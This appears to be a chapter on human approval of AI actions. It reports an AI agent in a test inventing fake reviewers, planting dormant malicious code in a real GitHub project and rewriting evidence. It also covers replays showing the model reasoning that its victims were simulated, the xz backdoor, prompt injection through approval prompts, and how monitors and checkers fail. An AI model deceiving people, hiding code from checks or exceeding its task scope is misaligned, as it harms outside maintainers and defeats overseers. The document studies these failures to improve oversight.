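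The student and the maintainer were able to judge whether the action was right without knowing who was asking, because the evidence was in the code. The agent could invent any number of users, but it could not remove the malicious part without giving up its aim. An employee looking at a payment order has much less evidence, since a transfer to a thief can look identical to a transfer to a supplier. At Arup the harm depended on who had given the instruction, so a false identity was enough to cause it.

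People who judge only the code can miss an impostor whose code is good. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that opened a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun in February 2026. Within two weeks it had submitted 103 pull requests to 95 projects. Maintainers of some widely used projects accepted its work without knowing it came from an AI. The code met their standards, but accepting it gave the account a record that a later reviewer might take as a reason to trust it.

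GitHub's hold on automated checks probably did less to stop the agent than the two people did. When a newcomer proposes a change, GitHub can delay the project's checks until a maintainer allows them to run. The Hacker News describes this as a control that got in the agent's way. But the agent had written its malicious code to stay inactive during such checks, so running them would probably not have revealed it. The checks might have passed and given the maintainer false confidence.

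As in Petrov's case, one correct refusal is poor evidence of a high catch rate. The agent's several attempts were also far from independent, because Demir's first warning had put everyone on guard. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several of the incidents as narrow, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### The value of a second opinion from nobody

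The AI agent posed as two users in the discussion, so readers saw what looked like two people disagreeing with one. The fake colleagues on the Arup call also came from a single source.

Suppose honest reviewers approve 95% of sound changes and 20% of malicious ones, like the reviewer in the earlier office example. An endorsement from one of them multiplies the odds that a change is sound by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.2). Suppose instead that the reviewer of half the malicious changes is the impostor's own second account, which always approves. The chance that a malicious change is endorsed rises to 60%, and an endorsement multiplies the odds by less than 1.6. If the impostor supplies the reviewer for every malicious change, an endorsement is no evidence that a change is sound.

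An unexpected endorsement can even count against a change, because strangers seldom review small changes to small projects. In a made-up example, if one in 50 sound changes attracted a quick endorsement from an unknown user, and half of all impostors arranged one, such an endorsement would multiply the odds that a change was malicious by 25. On a busy project, real users comment all the time, so a maintainer would need some idea of what is normal there.

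Counting votes would have misled the maintainer, but anyone could check Demir's claim that particular code did something harmful. The agent tried to prevent this by rewriting the record. Someone who arrived late and read only the new version might have failed to find what Demir had described and concluded that his accusation was false. The older version therefore matters as much as the current one, and a requester who replaces it during a dispute gives the reviewer reason to be suspicious.

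The agent's replies did shake Demir, but unlike the people who discussed policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, he had something he could test.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the agent had behaved this way. For AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model's full written reasoning, while the August report had relied on summaries of it.

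The August report had left open whether the agent treated its targets as real people in its reasoning. The evidence was mixed. The agent once ruled out attacking a public software library because of the harm this could do in the real world. Shortly before opening the pull request, it concluded that GitHub was probably genuine. Yet it called the two developers "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise.

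Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from the moment the agent was about to submit the malicious change. On a long task, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developers had no connection with the exercise and that an attack would have consequences for real people. In some replays they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer. A simulator provided all outside responses, so no replay could harm anyone.

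The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. It took about four, on average, before the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing it.) When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Adding a direct prohibition therefore worked far better than the clarifications alone, which should have been enough. With only 25 replays, though, the true failure rate with the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

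The model often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one of the most common, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI in the exercise because the project contained an instruction file for Claude. Many human programmers use Claude, so the file did not show that the maintainer was an AI. The model sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. It also argued, circularly, that the person under attack could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never require an attack on one.

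Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also stated this conclusion more often as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change, since a second AI model that assessed the replies in 25 replays found that they counted against a connection in 18 replays and supported a connection in only one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", or reasoning that favours whichever conclusion allows the task to continue. They suspect that training had rewarded models for completing tasks in this way, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data and describe their evidence as indirect. A model's written reasoning may also differ from whatever produces its behaviour.

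An approver who read this agent's reasoning would often have found an explanation of why the targets were legitimate, and no sign that it intended to deceive an outsider. Asking the agent directly would sometimes have worked better, because in the replays it admitted the harm when questioned. But it then carried on when left alone, so a truthful answer does not guarantee that the agent's next action will be harmless.

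Other models behaved like this too. In a separate test of eight models with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Anthropic models tried in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

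The newer models were much more likely to recognise that the test was about their conduct and may have behaved better for that reason, so their low figures may not mean they are safer. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the simulation's tool results were fabricated.

### Where Anthropic's analysis differs

Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", so Anthropic and AISI agree on the main judgement. Their numbers differ partly because they measured different things. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI's replays started with an attack already under way and tested whether the model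 would continue it. A model could easily be less likely to start an attack than to continue one.

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models were a large improvement over Mythos 5. AISI's analysis is less reassuring because AISI would not attribute the improvement to better alignment while the newer models were so much better at recognising tests.

The two accounts differ most clearly on detection. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that, in another Mythos 5 incident, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. Both claims could be true. Creating false identities and arguing with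 strangers may be easier to spot than whatever happened in the other incident, and Anthropic may have several monitors. But outsiders cannot test the claim about this case from what Anthropic has published.

AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters had attacked real targets. This is a fair criticism of the setup, but the setup only explains how the agent could reach real people, not why it invented a reviewer without being told to.

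AISI now plans to add a confirmation step in which a second AI model, rather than a person, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The Hacker News reports that AISI expects difficulties because permitted and forbidden actions look much alike in a hacking test.

### The patient impostor of xz

The agent spent about a day and a half on its deception. An impostor who targeted XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, spent more than two years. The tools' maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid.

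In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. The following spring, other users complained on the project's mailing list that it was moving too slowly. One, who called himself Jigar Kumar, said there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. The complainers are not known to exist outside such messages. Investigators widely believe that whoever was behind Jia Tan invented them, although nobody has proved it.

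The pressure worked, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly and publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan, who may have been more than one person, released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. Another user with almost no history then asked Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt an updated release.

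Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while measuring the database's performance on a test version of Debian. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd error messages from a few weeks before. He traced the problem to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor was in test versions of several Linux systems but had not reached the stable versions that most servers run.

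Freund, like Demir, recognised the harm before the impostor. In his first public message he wrote that he had originally suspected that Debian's own package was compromised. He then said that someone might have broken into Jia Tan's computer. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

| | myNetwork, 2026 | XZ Utils, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | About 34 hours | About 28 months before the backdoor's release |
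| Standing of the impostor | A newcomer | A trusted maintainer |
| What the invented users asked for | Acceptance of one change | A new maintainer |
| Who decided on the malicious code | The real maintainer | The impostor |
| How someone found it | Demir examined and tested the proposed code | Freund investigated a delay of half a second |
| When | Before acceptance | About five weeks after release |

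The myNetwork maintainer had to approve code from a stranger, whose newness was a reason for care. Jia Tan, by contrast, had gained enough trust over time to become the person who approved releases, so he did not need to deceive anyone about the malicious version when he released it. Invented users helped him get that position, whereas the AI agent used them only to win one decision.

The pressure on Collin was also better targeted. His critics made demands that sounded reasonable to a tired, conscientious man, and they offered him relief. Brandt's endorsement, by contrast, came during a dispute about malware, when the maintainer had an obvious reason to be careful. An agent that had first offered a few months of honest bug fixes would have been harder to refuse.

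Both discoveries depended on luck, Freund's more than Demir's. A more efficient backdoor might not have slowed logins enough for anyone to notice, and few people would have investigated a half-second delay. Demir was on GitHub because he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his portfolio. But he was looking at proposed changes, where someone ought to find malicious code, and the warning signs were visible there. Many small projects have no outsider looking at their proposed changes.

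AI could reduce the work of slowly gaining maintainers' trust. Whoever ran the Jia Tan persona had to keep it up for years to gain control of one project, whereas Kai Gritun's operator had an agent working on 95 projects within two weeks. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, told Reuters that autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts. In no published case has an agent kept up a deception for years, but an operator with hundreds of projects in progress could succeed even if only a few exhausted maintainers trusted the agent.

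Requiring contributors to prove that they are human would have stopped miraholt31 and Lena Brandt if the proof was reliable, but not Jia Tan, assuming a person was behind that name. It would also turn away honest programmers who prefer to stay anonymous. A two-person rule for releases would help more often, provided the second person reads the code and did not join on the first person's recommendation. That is hard for a small project like XZ Utils, which had two maintainers in 2024, one of whom was the impostor, Jia Tan.

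## Approval prompts in AI agents

The maintainer who refused the malicious code in July 2026 had no prior connection to the agent that had written it. Far more often, the person who approves an AI agent's action is the agent's own user, who may do so dozens of times a day. An agent runs commands, sends messages or spends money through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. The program that passes on these calls can hold one until the user answers an approval prompt.

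### When an agent asks

Products differ in what triggers a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

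A prompt typically shows the command or a short description of the action, with buttons to allow it once, always allow it, or refuse. "Always allow" saves a rule that lets the agent make any matching call without asking. A rule for a code formatter permits little, but a rule for Python permits any Python program the agent can write, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

Many users save broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

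Settings can also do less than their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not use the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. ChatGPT asked before every action that its permission settings covered. However, its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely. These products change often, so some of this may no longer hold.

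### Who writes the description

The agent that proposes an action may also write the description in the approval prompt. Suppose the user sees the request "Remove temporary files", but the command would delete a folder containing the only copy of a thesis. The agent may be wrong about the folder, or it may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, email or document it read, which is called prompt injection. Authentication doesn't prevent this attack, because the request does come from the user's own agent. The attacker is still an impostor, because the user mistakes the attacker's request for the agent's.

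A prompt that shows the exact command is harder to falsify, but it can still omit information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the screen doesn't show what the file contains.

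In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model approves the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic designed this checker to guard against misleading descriptions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the checker did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results.

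### Approval rates

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%, and thought a rate that high suggested that many users were approving by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate cannot show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Someone who approved 93% of those requests would be refusing seven times as many as necessary.

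The invented reviewers below each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests refused, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and cautious | 93% | 10 | 60 |
| Refuses at random | 93% | about 1 | about 69 |
| Attentive, less cautious | 97% | 10 | 20 |
| Refuses at random, less often | 97% | about 0 | about 30 |

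Of two people with the same approval rate, one may therefore catch every harmful request and the other almost none. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, and takes this as a sign that they read plans more closely. That may be true, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests they catch either.

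According to a wiki summary of another Anthropic study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). More interruptions may mean closer supervision, but users who approve each step have less need to interrupt the agent because they can stop it by refusing.

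Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Careful code review cannot make up for this, because an agent may read a password file without leaving a trace in the code.

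Wu and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about AI agents in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually. Of all the practitioners surveyed, 70.1% said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. Yet developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action.

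### Habituation to older warnings

People had learned to click through permission requests long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite Felt and colleagues (2012), who found that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. They also cite Böhme and Köpsell (2010), who found that people accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found more mixed results for browser security warnings, whose effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

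Repetition is a greater problem with agents. A browser displays a security warning when it detects something suspicious, but an agent that asks before every command interrupts the user even when nothing is wrong. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### Tests with planted requests

Anthropic ran the largest test of whether users catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

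Auto mode's checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both the checker and a person to approve would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%. If the checker's and the testers' errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes it impossible to calculate their sensitivity, d'.

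The checker has more trouble with actions that look reasonable. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

Independent experiments have found that people catch a much higher share of harmful or out-of-scope actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group had to approve or refuse every action. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful,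 and varied what the volunteers saw.

| Experiment | What users saw | Harmful or excessive requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompt | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan | Plain description of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% |
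| Hossain and colleagues | Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% |

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people became both more suspicious and better at telling the requests apart when they saw the combined effect instead of the short description (d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). Most of the gain came from showing them more facts, and the difference between the log and the combined effect could be due to chance. The extra information also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33.

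The share of bad requests probably explains much of the gap between these experiments and Anthropic's. When half the requests are harmful, people have good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. Some of the excessive actions in Yan's experiment were also harmless. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

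Users do even worse when they are not asked to judge a particular action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people with compromised agents, such as a recruitment assistant that obeyed a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants who saw a general warning at the start said afterwards that they had noticed, or might have noticed, anything questionable. The figure was 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted participants at the suspicious output. Technical experts did no better than the others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants were often highly confident while missing an agent's hidden programming errors.

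### Predicting the action first

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, proposes measuring whether people understand what they approve. Before approving an agent's action, the user types a plain-language prediction of it. The measurement compares this prediction with what the agent does, ignoring the agent's own description. If a user types "installs the latest version of the date library" and the agent installs a different package with a similar name, the mismatch is recorded even if the user clicked "approve".

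The planted misbehaviours include altered details, substituted actions, hidden side effects and misleading summaries. The design would show how often users catch them and how often they object to clean requests. It compares prediction with ordinary confirmation and with checking questions that the agent writes. A compromised agent could use such questions to draw attention away from the problem, and the design also tests for this.

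The poster's abstract contains no results, so it is unknown whether prediction raises the catch rate. It might, because people cannot easily write a prediction without thinking about the request, but they could copy the agent's description into the box. At 15 seconds each, 50 predictions would take more than 12 minutes, and users already switch off prompts that take much less time.

### Other ways to design the prompt

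The simplest change is to ask less often, and only about more serious actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is tired and may approve the one request that matters. The drop in Anthropic's test from 17% to 5% fits this argument. But in Yan's study, participants who set rules in advance saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they postponed most of the decisions. A session of 18 actions may also be too short to cause fatigue.

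If users are to see fewer prompts, a filter must pick out the serious actions, and it can miss some. Suppose a filter flags 83% of harmful actions and asks the user only about those. If the user refuses 60% of them, this stops about 50% of all harmful actions. If the user refuses 14%, it stops about 12%, whereas blocking everything the filter flags would stop 83%. Claude Code's auto mode mostly blocks flagged actions. The agent then looks for a safer route, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

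Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task permits them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the observed effects to an automated approver, and undoes the changes if the approver refuses. When they hid harmful behaviour inside the tools that a command used, Caper let it through in 7.8% of cases, while six existing systems each let it through in at least 35.3%. Caper also blocked 1.0% of the matching safe tasks. Undoing changes works well for files, but nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Malicious code can also stay inactive during a trial run. The agent in July 2026 had designed its code to do this during automated checks.

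Delay is a weaker form of reversibility. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This interrupts people less than a prompt, but the action goes ahead if the user is looking elsewhere, so a countdown suits a calendar entry better than a payment.

Software can also build the description from the action itself. Hossain and colleagues' system records what the agent does with each file, so the prompt can state that the attachment came from the full invoice rows. The record has to be right, and in a separate test the system detected 89.2% of violations, so a user would have had no warning about the rest. Adding a reliable description may not be enough if the agent's version stays on the screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a simulated approver that relied on the agent's text whenever that text was visible. A description of the action's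 real effect did not protect this approver until the researchers removed the agent's explanation.

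## Rules that require a human decision: US Directive 3000.09 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Companies that sell AI agents decide for themselves when a person must approve an action. Governments have begun to set rules for weapons and for civilian AI that can seriously affect people's lives. Two of the best known are Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Both require that a person be able to judge what the machine does, but neither requires anyone to measure how often that person judges correctly.

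### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public text of the directive, which dates from 2012. Its central rule is that any weapon with autonomous functions must be designed so that the people in charge of it can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets more concrete requirements for the weapon itself, which must work against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators and show them how to switch functions on and off.

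Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it covers three kinds of weapons: semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected; supervised weapons, which an operator can halt; and weapons that select and attack targets with no further intervention. US policy prohibits none of them. "Human judgment" means that people take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually.

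An attack could satisfy the directive even if nobody confirms the individual strikes. For example, a commander might judge that a certain valley contains no friendly radars and few civilians, then send a drone to pick its own targets there, destroying any air-defence radar it finds during the next two hours.

A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. This flexibility is justified because the same directive covers a ship's gun that has seconds to hit a missile and a drone that can circle for an hour. But the directive sets no minimum time or evidence that an inspector could use to decide whether an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target exercised judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 text.

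The directive relies on senior officials instead of a definition. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery firing automatically at missiles seems to fit that exemption, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

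The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that proposes targets, such as Maven, when a person approves the target and a separate weapon carries out the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right, because it may decide what to strike and when. That would at least direct the review to the stage where the mistake about the school in Minab went unnoticed.

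### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text mentions AI mostly when telling officials to write the requirements and guidance.

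The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition describes a human on the loop. An updated directive could also require human approval before each action, but it would not have to do so to comply with the memorandum.

The military's targeting doctrine is moving the same way. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an unpublished revision from April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for such decisions but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That is a stronger promise than the directive makes, but its strength depends largely on which decisions count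 as critical.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has moved to write the existing wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A future secretary would find a statute harder to drop than a directive, but putting these phrases in a statute would not make them easier to apply.

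### The British debate

British defence officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times. One official said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop".

Britain's published policy was already looser than that requirement. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and has accepted that people may provide that involvement by setting a weapon's limits in advance. The officials may therefore be able to relax the stricter requirement without changing the policy's wording.

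The official's remark is a weak argument, because an adversary's indifference does not show whether British approvers prevent mistakes. A better argument is that radio jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Semafor notes that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming does this. A drone that must get permission to strike is useless without the link, though a drone sent to attack a building chosen before launch does not need it.

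*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in the British plans, and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether removing the human had increased or reduced wrongful deaths.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have spoken more firmly about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. It was the two countries' first such statement, but it is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance.

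The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further and promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The difference matters because the Lima statement does not mention the warning systems that inform the decision, and the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose in those systems.

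American policy has since become less clear. Guidance issued under Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from these critical actions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinds that guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex that could restore the ban. Congress had also declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, or the validation of messages from command authorities. The provision is unusual in addressing authentication as well as human control.

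### Article 14

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
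- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together the two articles come close to meeting Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight on power and knowledge, but are weaker on time and motive. A bank that told a competent, trained clerk to clear 400 credit decisions a day could argue that it had met every listed requirement.

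Few other laws mention automation bias, but Article 14 requires only awareness of it, which may not help much. The volunteers in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues had heard that the robot was fallible, and they still deferred to it in most disagreements.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of a crowd by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A system that scans 50,000 faces a day at a railway station and wrongly matches one in 10,000 would produce 150 false matches in 30 days. If one reviewer approves 20% of these, 30 innocent people face questioning. A second reviewer with the same error rate reduces that to 6 if the two make independent errors, but only to 18 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their errors could easily be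 correlated, since both compare the same two photographs. Under the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically, but such a log cannot show whether the second person examined the match before approving it.

National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Agencies in these fields are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could apply to many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover.

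The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 would therefore not cover a system like Lavender, even if an EU member's army used it.

Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

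### Compliance by a person who changes nothing

A rule can put a person into a process without giving them any influence over its result. Chiodo and colleagues define this precisely using an oracle machine, a program that pauses to ask an outside source a question. They represent the program's possible courses as a tree and call a question to the human "real" only if different answers lead to branches with different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output. By this test, trivial monitoring contains no real questions, an endpoint action contains one, and an involved interaction contains several.

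Suppose a housing office uses software that rejects an applicant and shows a clerk two buttons, "confirm" and "review again". The second button runs the same software on the same data and produces the same rejection. The office can truthfully say that a person took part in every decision, but neither button lets the clerk change the outcome.

The law does not accept every such arrangement. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the words "effective" in the AI Act and "meaningful" in guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggest that trivial monitoring alone is insufficient. They discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose automated scores lenders used when deciding on loans. Lenders were formally free to ignore the scores. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Courts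 can therefore consider how lenders use the scores in practice, but only if someone sues and can show how lenders behave.

Article 14 is harder to enforce in this way because it mainly concerns what the overseer can do. An overseer who can reverse any output but never does may still be complying fully. The formal model has the same limit. It records which answers could change the result, but someone asked 20 questions that could each change it can still accept the machine's suggestion every time.

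Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of ways in which human involvement fails. It has five categories, which fit earlier cases well:

| Category | Some of the failures listed | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Erroneous output, unexpected input | The Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile |
| Process and workflow | Too little power, time or support | Officers in Gaza said they had orders not to examine the evidence |
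| Human–machine interface | Incomplete output, poor display, insufficient training | The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude |
| The human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | Testers approved dangerous commands late in a long session |
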